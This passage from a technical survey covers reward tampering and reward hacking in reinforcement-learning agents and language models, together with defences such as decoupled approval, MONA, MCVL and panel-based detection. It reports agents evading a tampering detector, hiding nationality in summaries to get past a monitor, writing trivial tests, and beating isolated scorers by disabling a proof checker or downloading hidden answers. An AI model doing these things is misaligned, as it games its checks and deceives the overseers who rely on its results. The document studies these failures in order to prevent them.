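where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take its best next action, even if the supervisor is about to stop it. Q-learning therefore ends up with the policy it would have learned without a supervisor. Evolution strategies, which search for policies with high total reward and ignore everything else, can learn to avoid the supervisor when interruptions cost reward. Another algorithm, Sarsa, can do either, depending on whether its update uses the action the policy chose or the action that was carried out.

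Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may ignore changes to its reward function in the same way. That would not be enough to stop it from tampering, because Q-learning normally learns from the rewards it receives, and tampering raises them. Langlois and Everitt also found that algorithms that ignore overrides don't learn to avoid damaging themselves.

The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents requires two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may gain by changing it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. The second is that the reward for a state depends only on that state, not on the settings in force when the agent reaches it. TI-considering agents require a third assumption, that the reward function contains no information about how the world works.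 Otherwise, the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

### Learning a reward function the agent can't steer

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. An agent that expects to learn more about its goal could plan ahead, for example by not destroying things that may turn out to matter. But if what it learns depends on its own actions, it may steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

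*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. If the answer is banking, the child can earn 10 points by becoming a banker. If it is medicine, the child can earn 1 point by becoming a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and so asks the mother to earn more points.

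Armstrong and colleagues show that such a learner may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother loses the child 2 points whatever the career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than 1. But asking her is the worse choice by both of the functions the child might end up with. Asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 8 by the banking function, and 1 instead of −1 by the medical function.

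An agent can still benefit from tampering even if its actions must leave the learned reward function unchanged on average. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the average is the same, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

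They therefore propose a stricter condition, uninfluenceable learning, under which the reward function must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For instance, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

Direct learning applies this to the intended reward function. The agent treats the intended settings θ\* as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it, and maximizes the expected value of Σ R(sₜ; θ\*). Suppose the agent in the gridworld thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. Putting a diamond in the goal area is then worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0 per step on average. After asking the user, the agent can earn 1 per step either way, so it goes to the user first if it knows the answer is trustworthy.

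The agent has no reason to falsify the feedback, since that would leave θ\* unchanged and only make the agent worse informed. Everitt and colleagues prove this under assumptions much like those for TI-considering agents, applied to the feedback instead of the reward function. They also mention that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user, since it may still want more feedback than the user wants to give.

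Direct learning also needs a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible θ\*. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes θ\*, so the designer has to supply it. One proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want. But an agent with this rule would misread feedback that it had corrupted, perhaps by accident, because that feedback doesn't come from a rational person. An agent with a bad rule may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

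Counterfactual learning removes the need to specify such a rule. The designer chooses a safe policy that has little effect on the user. The agent predicts what the reward function would have become if it had followed that policy, then maximizes the predicted function. In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Walking around the user no longer helps, because the prediction is based on the safe policy, whatever path the agent actually takes.

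This design needs the same three assumptions as the TI-considering agent, and the agent must also be able to predict what the user would have said if it had followed the safe policy. The agent can also disregard real corrections. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase and the user tells it to be careful. If the safe policy was to stand still in the hall, the robot would have broken nothing and the user would have said nothing, so the robot ignores the warning.

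Both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the TI-ignoring design, so that the agent plans for what it will learn but ignores changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Rewarding the history or the agent's beliefs

These designs remove the reason to change the reward function, but not the reason to feed it false inputs. The chess agent that does not rewrite its own goal might still alter the program that reports the state of the board, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge. A current-RF agent whose reward function takes camera images would gain by taping a picture of a diamond over the lens, because its current reward function also rewards that image.

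One approach is to compute the reward from the agent's full history of actions and observations instead of only its latest observation. In the version of the gridworld with fake diamonds, such a reward function can give reward only if the agent takes the two steps that finish the task and then stops, so faking diamonds brings no reward. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task.

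The proof isn't much use in practice, because a designer who already knows the right sequence could program the agent to carry it out. A useful reward function has to reward success however the agent achieves it, and also detect tampering, for example when diamonds appear just after the agent stood on the square that makes fakes. Such a function is harder to write, and a learned one could make mistakes of its own.

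In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed basing the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. The reward then depends on the state of the environment according to this model, and observations matter only because they keep the model accurate.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent watches a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the next position. If it keeps watching, it can be sure on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages

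(3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

The agent also has a delusion box that lets it set its own observation. The reward depends on whether the agent's guess matches the position in its model. An agent that blocks its own view can only guess at random and gets an average reward of 0.5, so the agent does not use the box. If the reward depended instead on whether the guess matched the observation, the agent could use the box to make them match and get a reward of 1 every time.

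Hibbard argues from examples and doesn't prove a general result. The argument also assumes that the agent needs fresh observations. In a world without chance events, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything without observing it, so this kind of reward would give it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

Before the agent has learned its model, the designer also has to specify which part of that model the reward refers to. Hibbard suggests providing descriptions or pictures, such as a person's name and photographs, which a program then matches to the learned model. The program can fail to find a match, or it can match the wrong thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of a camera pointed at a number raises the same difficulty. If the diamond and its image have always appeared together, a description of a diamond could match either one in the model.

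A modern agent's beliefs may be the internal state of a neural network, a long list of unlabeled numbers. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can interpret those numbers accurately. Otherwise the agent may reach belief states that the reward function misinterprets, which is reward gaming again. Retraining can also change what the numbers mean. If (0.9, 0.1) used to mean that the diamond is probably in place and now means the opposite, an unchanged reward function will reward the wrong belief. An agent that plans for such changes has a reason to prevent updates to its own world model, whereas a TI-ignoring agent doesn't.

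The agent's beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. In the gridworld, the agent can clear all the fakes from its view, so a network trained to predict future observations has to keep track of the real diamonds. If the fakes were permanent, the network could predict every image without tracking them. Hibbard argues more generally in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that an agent with a bad model of the world has more urgent problems than wireheading, as does a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

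### Testing each experience before learning from it

Most of this work is theoretical. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by present standards into a training method, MCVL. It works with algorithms that store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Before MCVL starts, the agent trains on a set of experiences without any hacking, which gives it a first reward model and a first value function. After that, it handles each new experience as follows:

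1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and value function.
4. If the policy trained with the experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

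The score for a run of n steps is

r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ),

where r̂ is the reward model and Q the value function. Both keep learning from the stored experiences, but they stay fixed during a comparison.

In a variant of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. When the agent first receives +10, the reward is far from the predicted value, which triggers the check. The copy trained on this experience learns to go after rocks. The current reward model still gives rocks −1, so this copy scores lower and the agent discards the experience.

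Looking this far ahead was necessary. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value function favours the new behaviour, and by then the standards the agent uses to judge that behaviour have shifted too.

They tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In all seven tasks, its final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. The same algorithms without MCVL learned to hack. A much simpler method freezes the reward model after the initial training and lets the agent learn from everything. The last column of the table shows whether it did as well as MCVL.

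| Task | Exploit | Frozen reward model did as well as the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | Yes |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region pays +50 | Yes |
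| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at speed trigger a bonus | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running with the front held low triggers a bonus | Yes |

Freezing the reward model is close to the simplest form of current-RF optimization, since the agent keeps judging everything by the function it had at one moment. It worked in five of the seven tasks, which is good evidence for the basic idea but weaker evidence for MCVL's elaborate check. The clearest evidence for the check comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs with the frozen model ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, Opryshko and colleagues gave MCVL a world model whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort, and without it the method didn't prevent hacking. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn such a model.

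The method also ranked the best honest policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking policy, which a penalty for leaving the safe policy often can't do. Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty strength that would produce this ranking in Rocks and Diamonds and found none in any of ten runs.

They also prove that if the score is within ε of a policy's true return, accepting an experience leaves the agent at most 2ε worse off than the copy trained without it. One copy's score can be too high by ε and the other's too low by ε, so a larger gap would show up in the comparison. However, ε may not be small. With the usual gridworld settings (γ = 0.95 and n = 30) and rewards between −1 and 1 per step, an error of 0.1 per step in the reward model can add up to about 1.6. These errors probably matter less in practice because the same networks score both copies, so their mistakes partly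 cancel.

Training the simulated robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. In most of the gridworlds, each copy trains for at least 5,000 steps every time the check runs. The agent also needs an environment to run the copies in. All the main experiments used the simulator itself. The team tried a learned substitute only in Box Moving, where it worked.

The initial experiences are the harder requirement to meet. For the gridworlds, the team built safe versions with the exploit removed. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never trigger the exploit. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training prevented hacking in every run, but without any initial training the agent hacked as it would have without MCVL. The check can also fail when the scene looks unfamiliar. In Absent Supervisor, showing ten supervisors on the screen instead of one didn't change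 the task, but the agent identified harmful experiences less consistently.

### A reward function that was wrong from the start

Each of these designs takes some standard as given and stops the agent from escaping it. The TI-considering agent that gathers rocks follows its standard perfectly, but the standard is wrong. Everitt, Filan and colleagues remark that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

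The same applies to a learned scorer. Robometer gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so a current-RF agent that used Robometer as its present function would still have a strong reason to open that drawer, even though it would have no reason to tamper with Robometer. MCVL wouldn't help with the boat that circles the lagoon either. Opryshko and colleagues explain that once the reward model has learned to reward hitting targets, the check will accept experiences that teach the agent to hit more of them.

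Direct learning comes closest to addressing the problem, since the agent doesn't treat its current reward function as final. But it still depends on the designer's initial assumptions about what people might want and how their feedback reveals it. If those are wrong, the agent can become confident in the wrong goal. With a TI-ignoring agent, the user can at least replace a bad reward function without the agent resisting, though someone has to notice the problem first.

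Everitt and colleagues also limit their analysis to the objective the designer specifies. A network trained on that objective may learn to pursue something else, such as the score it received during training. If it does, proofs about the specified objective are of little use for predicting its behavior.

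## Separating the feedback from the actions it judges

An agent has no reason to tamper with feedback that its actions can't change. In Africa and Ting's experiment, for example, language models inflated their own grades less when the grades no longer determined their reward. A robot's actions are harder to separate from its feedback, because the robot shares a room with the camera and often with the people who judge it.

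### What an agent can learn from corrupted rewards

In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well an agent can do when some of its rewards are wrong. In their model, a corrupt reward decision process, every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

observed reward = C_s(true reward),

where the corruption function C_s can differ from state to state. Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. Elsewhere it may leave the reward unchanged.

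The robot can't tell from its rewards whether the shower's reward is corrupt or truly high. It could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. To see why, suppose the true reward is either r in every state or 1 − r in every state, and the corruption makes the two cases look identical. The agent behaves the same way in both, so any gain in one case is offset by an equal loss in the other.

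Ordinary reinforcement learning can come close to the worst possible regret even when the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, can reach every state and has plenty of good ones to choose from. The agent goes wherever the observed reward is highest, which may be a corrupt state. An agent that treats its rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly if it can't find out which states are corrupt.

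In a small gridworld experiment, one tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while the goal tiles were worth 0.9. A Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true average of only 0.01. Agents that chose at random among the tiles with high observed rewards, a method called quantilization, earned between 0.67 and 0.77. Quantilization works well only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

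### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, all evidence about the shower comes from a corrupted sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could be in the kitchen when it asks a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

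Suppose there are two states, A and B, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the feedback it receives there. In both states, it hears that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If that were false, both states would be corrupting the feedback, so the agent can be sure that B is the good state.

Without decoupled feedback, an agent receives reports about state A only when it is in A, and about state B only when it is in B. If the reports give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and at most one report is false, the agent can rule out that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. But it cannot tell whether both states are worth 0, both are worth 1, or both reports are correct.

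Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can ask about that state from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, since most of the answers will then be right. Occasional careful evaluations by a person could meet the first condition if the agent receives them in a laboratory where nothing interferes with the feedback. Demonstrations are less reliable because what a person does in one state mostly reveals the value of nearby states, so the only evidence about a corrupt region may come from inside it.

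This cross-checking helps against errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, but not against mistakes the judge makes everywhere. Robometer, for instance, would presumably reward opening the wrong drawer no matter where the robot was when it received the feedback.

### Putting the scorer out of reach

Designers can also separate feedback from actions by isolating the scorer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested using a sandbox to keep the agent away from its reward signal. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that much of reinforcement learning already works this way. An agent in a simulator normally can't reach the code that computes its reward, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically apart from the machines that compute its reward. Training only on data recorded in advance also prevents the agent from influencing its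 feedback, but developers are likely to alternate between collecting data and training on it.

A scorer that relies on observations can't be completely isolated from the agent. A camera has to see the place where the robot works, so the robot can block its view even if the scoring program runs in another building. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that tampering is easier to avoid when the task involves inanimate objects than when the agent has to talk to the person who judges it.

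Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, measured the effect of isolation on benchmarks for language-model agents. They traced which recorded exploits each of six standard mechanisms alone would have prevented. Running the scorer in an environment separate from the agent's would have removed most of the exposure in four of their seven categories of weakness. None of the six helped when the scorer checks the wrong thing or "fails open", meaning it lets a run pass when a check breaks down.

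In two of their cases, an agent got past a separate scorer without tampering with the scorer itself. One agent had to prove a theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. It submitted an invalid proof along with source code that switched off an essential part of the proof checker. The isolated scorer rebuilt the project as submitted and gave it full marks. The other agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format, and its submission passed all ten tests.

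Isolation is still useful because it stops many simple attacks. But it blocks only the routes that the designers thought of, and a more capable agent is more likely to find another route and to recognize that using it would increase its reward.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can influence every channel that carries its feedback. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is, including its expected later effects. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future rewards, and it learns to take whichever action has the highest approval now.

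Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy. This is the query, which it only asks about.
3. The supervisor gives a score for the query. The agent's real action may corrupt this score before it arrives.
4. The learning algorithm uses the score to make the query more or less likely in future. It learns nothing directly about the action that the agent carried out.

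In a simpler scheme, the agent would propose an action, wait for a score and only then act, so the action would come too late to corrupt its own score. Decoupled approval has much the same effect without making the agent wait for the supervisor.

Suppose an agent can work, which receives an approval of 1, or press a button, which receives 0 but adds 5 to the next feedback. An ordinary agent receives feedback on the action it took, so it gets 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing the button and 1 for working, and it learns to press the button.

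Now let a decoupled agent press the button with probability p. The extra 5 arrives with probability p whichever action the agent asks about, so the average scores are

- 1 + 5p for a query about working, and
- 0 + 5p for a query about pressing.

Working always averages 1 more than pressing. If the agent presses half the time, for example, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5. The agent therefore learns to work, and as it presses less often, the inflation disappears.

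The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, and let c be the amount that the agent's real action adds. A policy gradient method multiplies the score by ∇ log π(k), the direction in which to change the policy to make k more likely. Because the agent draws the action and the query independently, the average update is

average of δ(k) ∇ log π(k) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k)).

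The last average is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so no change to the policy can make every action more likely at once. The average update is therefore the same as it would have been without corruption, but a large c makes individual updates noisier.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of Q-learning in small environments. This version has to correct for getting feedback on some actions more often than others, or it can learn to tamper.

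### When tampering favours itself

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if taking an action raises the feedback on that action in particular, for example when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuading supervisors is a good idea.

Suppose the button adds 5 only to scores for pressing it. If the agent presses the button with probability p, a query about working gets a score of 1, while a query about pressing gets 5p on average. Pressing therefore scores higher if p is more than 0.2. An agent that starts by pressing the button 10% of the time will still learn to work, but one that starts at 30% will learn to press it every time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may remain safe in such cases if the agent rarely tries actions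 like pressing the button.

Corruption that replaces the score is less of a problem. If pressing the button fixes the score at 5 regardless of the query, the average for working is (1 − p) + 5p and the average for pressing is 5p. Working still averages 1 − p more than pressing, so the agent learns more slowly but still learns to work, unless it always presses the button.

### Rewards stored in blocks

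Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The world stores a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. To send a reward, the system moves one block to set that distance, and the agent then receives the number read from the blocks' positions. But the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the block that the system repositions corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other block corrupts every later reading.

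The main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The team counted an episode as tampering if the feedback sent and the feedback received ever differed by more than 10. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average true reward per episode.

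| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

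In the last row, about 6% of episodes count as tampering even though the agent gains nothing from tampering, presumably because the agent bumps into the blocks. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient had the same rate.

Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness rather than decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk across the room to the blocks. The agents with ordinary approval mostly collected apples, and tampered when their route happened to take them next to a block. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. It might have made little difference if the blocks had been far from the apples, and a much larger difference if the task had required the agent to handle the blocks.

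The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled episodes. When tested on an ordinary agent that wasn't in its training data, it caught every episode with tampering. The team then used it during training, subtracting a penalty for suspected tampering and ending the episode when the estimated probability passed 0.5. The agent eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. When the team used the same detector on an agent whose rewards were secure, tampering fell from 6% to 2%. A detector therefore seems more useful when the agent has little to gain by evading it.

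The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. It gave accurate approval and answered queries over roughly 100 million steps, which no person could do. The results show that the method removes the incentive to tamper when approval is accurate and plentiful, but they do not show how well it works with human supervisors.

### Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes

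Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use short-sightedness to prevent plans that need several steps, such as blocking a camera now in order to cheat later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training judges an action by

immediate reward + expected later rewards,

whereas MONA judges it by

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. An action that sets up a later reward hack gets no credit when the hack succeeds, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the hack, because the later reward is not included in the calculation. The action gets credit only if the overseer thinks in advance that it is a good idea.

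Camera Dropbox, a gridworld of 16 squares, shows the difference. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. If it first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and it can push both boxes into the hole. The second box adds another 1 and the step penalties total at most 0.5, so blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes always earns more than pushing in one.

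An ordinary agent that has scored twice credits part of the reward to the move that blocked the camera. Under MONA, that move earns no immediate reward, and the overseer has no reason to prefer it to pushing a box towards the hole. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that does the task as intended, and trained neural networks on both the ordinary and MONA objectives.

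*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training ended in reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and in the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that already blocked the camera every time, so it doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent plan more than one step ahead, hacking became more common. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started hacking only when it could plan further ahead. But a designer usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

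### Tests that are too easy to fail

Farquhar and colleagues also tried MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged.

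With MONA, the reward for the program no longer influenced how the model wrote its tests. The model wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the implemented reward but did better on tests not used in training. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized reward.

In another task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this.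 With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

The hidden signal returned when approval depended on outcomes. The team gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward the copy earned as the approval. The model quickly learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decision. Separating the judge from the agent did not prevent the hidden signal, because the judge's score still depended on the summary's effect.

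This limits who can act as the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer who struggles to predict an action's value could ask a research team or open a prediction market. But traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and uses it to score each action is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

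### Approval from a learned model

In practice, a learned model would probably have to provide much of the approval. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox in March 2026. Two simple classifiers, trained on recorded attempts, estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

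In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might have taught it to do the task or to exploit errors in the classifiers.

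The set-up was also easier than the problem MONA is meant to solve. One of the classifiers learned to recognize hacking, so somebody must already have identified the hack in the recorded attempts. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work for hacks that nobody has identified.

### What the overseer has to foresee

Overseers in decoupled approval and MONA need a good idea of what an action would lead to, whereas a scorer that judges a video can see what the robot did. In decoupled approval, the overseer has to judge actions that the agent may never take, and in MONA, the overseer has to judge actions without using their results. In Camera Dropbox, adding noise to the approval made one-step agents less reliable at the task, and agents without approval had to plan further ahead to do it.

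A person has no hope of judging a robot's individual motor commands. An instruction such as "clear the table" is easier to judge, but it can set off a long sequence of movements that includes blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, it may be hard to find a step that meets both conditions.

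MONA also makes it hard to teach good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. This is a real loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but when a learned model scores the outcome, a baffling move with a high score could just as well be an exploit.

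The agent can do better than the overseer could unaided, because recognizing a good action is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert could continue after each action, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

Single-step reward hacks remain possible. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. If somebody else had already blocked the camera in the gridworld, pushing in a second box would still earn an immediate reward of 1. An overseer who couldn't tell two drawers apart would approve of opening the wrong one. An agent may also try to make a bad action look good to the overseer, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval.

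MONA removes a training incentive, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be short-sighted. A language model may already have long-term aims from earlier training, and MONA wouldn't remove them. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers should first monitor those systems more closely, and use MONA if they couldn't tolerate even a few disguised failures and didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

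## Detecting exploitation during and after training

To detect when a rising score stops reflecting the task, a team needs something to compare the score with. The best comparison is a held-out measurement, such as the simulator's record of which drawer opened in *CriticHack*. On real hardware, where no such record exists, the team can compare the score with those other scorers give the same attempts. It can also check the scorer's internal signals for evidence that an attempt earned its high score in an unusual way.

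### A panel the policy never trained against

Wan and colleagues propose a protocol for the second option in their September 2026 survey of robot verifiers, their term for scorers. The team saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals during training. For each copy, it gives the attempts that the training scorer accepted to a panel of scorers not used in training, and reports the share that the panel rejects. The panel should also accept the attempts of a policy that has really improved, but should reject a growing share if the policy has only learned to exploit the training scorer.

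They also suggest a single number for the whole run. Let Δ_proxy be the gain from the first copy to the last according to the training scorer, and Δ_panel the gain according to the panel. The share of the gain that transfers is

Δ_panel / Δ_proxy.

Suppose the training scorer's acceptance rate rises from 30% to 70% and the panel's from 25% to 35%. The ratio is 10/40, so the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. A negative ratio means the panel's acceptance rate fell while the training scorer's rose. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing both gains along with the ratio, which becomes unstable when the training scorer's gain (Δ_proxy) is small.

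Both gains can be wrong in the same way if the panel shares the training scorer's weaknesses, as RoboReward would if it scored a policy trained on Robometer in the drawer task. To be useful, a panel needs members with different origins and preferably different evidence, such as video from a second camera.

Teams can't rely on error margins measured before training. Some robot scorers come with a margin chosen so that the true outcome falls inside it, say, 95% of the time. That guarantee assumes later attempts resemble the ones used to set the margin. Training against the scorer breaks this assumption because it changes which attempts the policy makes.

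Robotics has no shared test of how far a policy can optimize against a scorer before the score stops tracking the task. *CriticHack* measures this, but only for two tasks and a few scorers. Developers report the robustness of their own scorers, and the agreement rates that Wan and colleagues collected all come from attempts that nobody had selected to fool the scorer. The simulators and training code for a broader test already exist. Wan and colleagues want a benchmark that presents the same attempts to every scorer, but this alone could overrate a scorer if none of the attempts exposed its flaws. They therefore also recommend a fresh search for false positives against each scorer. Robotics researchers have not yet run such a search on a learned scorer.

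Language-model researchers have started to build tests for reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a scorer so that researchers can study how each one leads to hacking. It also introduces an automated detector that looks for hacking in the model's attempts during training.

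### What a panel found in language models

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to grade answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question's rubric listed what a good answer should contain. One model checked the answers against the rubric during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubric, but only for evaluation.

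Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the rubric items for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject) / (weight of all new credits).

With GPT-4o-mini as the training scorer, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the scorer, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

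Part of the rise may not be exploitation. A policy's answers vary from one check to the next, so some items gain credit by chance even when the policy has stopped changing. As honest improvement slows, these chance gains make up a larger share of new credits. Scores on HealthBench, a separate health benchmark, are firmer evidence of a real decline. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

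The two training scorers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when it merely implied the required statement, or when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

A panel can't find problems that the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger training scorer, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's items but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A panel of robot scorers that all check only whether the drawer is open would likewise miss that the robot broke the handle.

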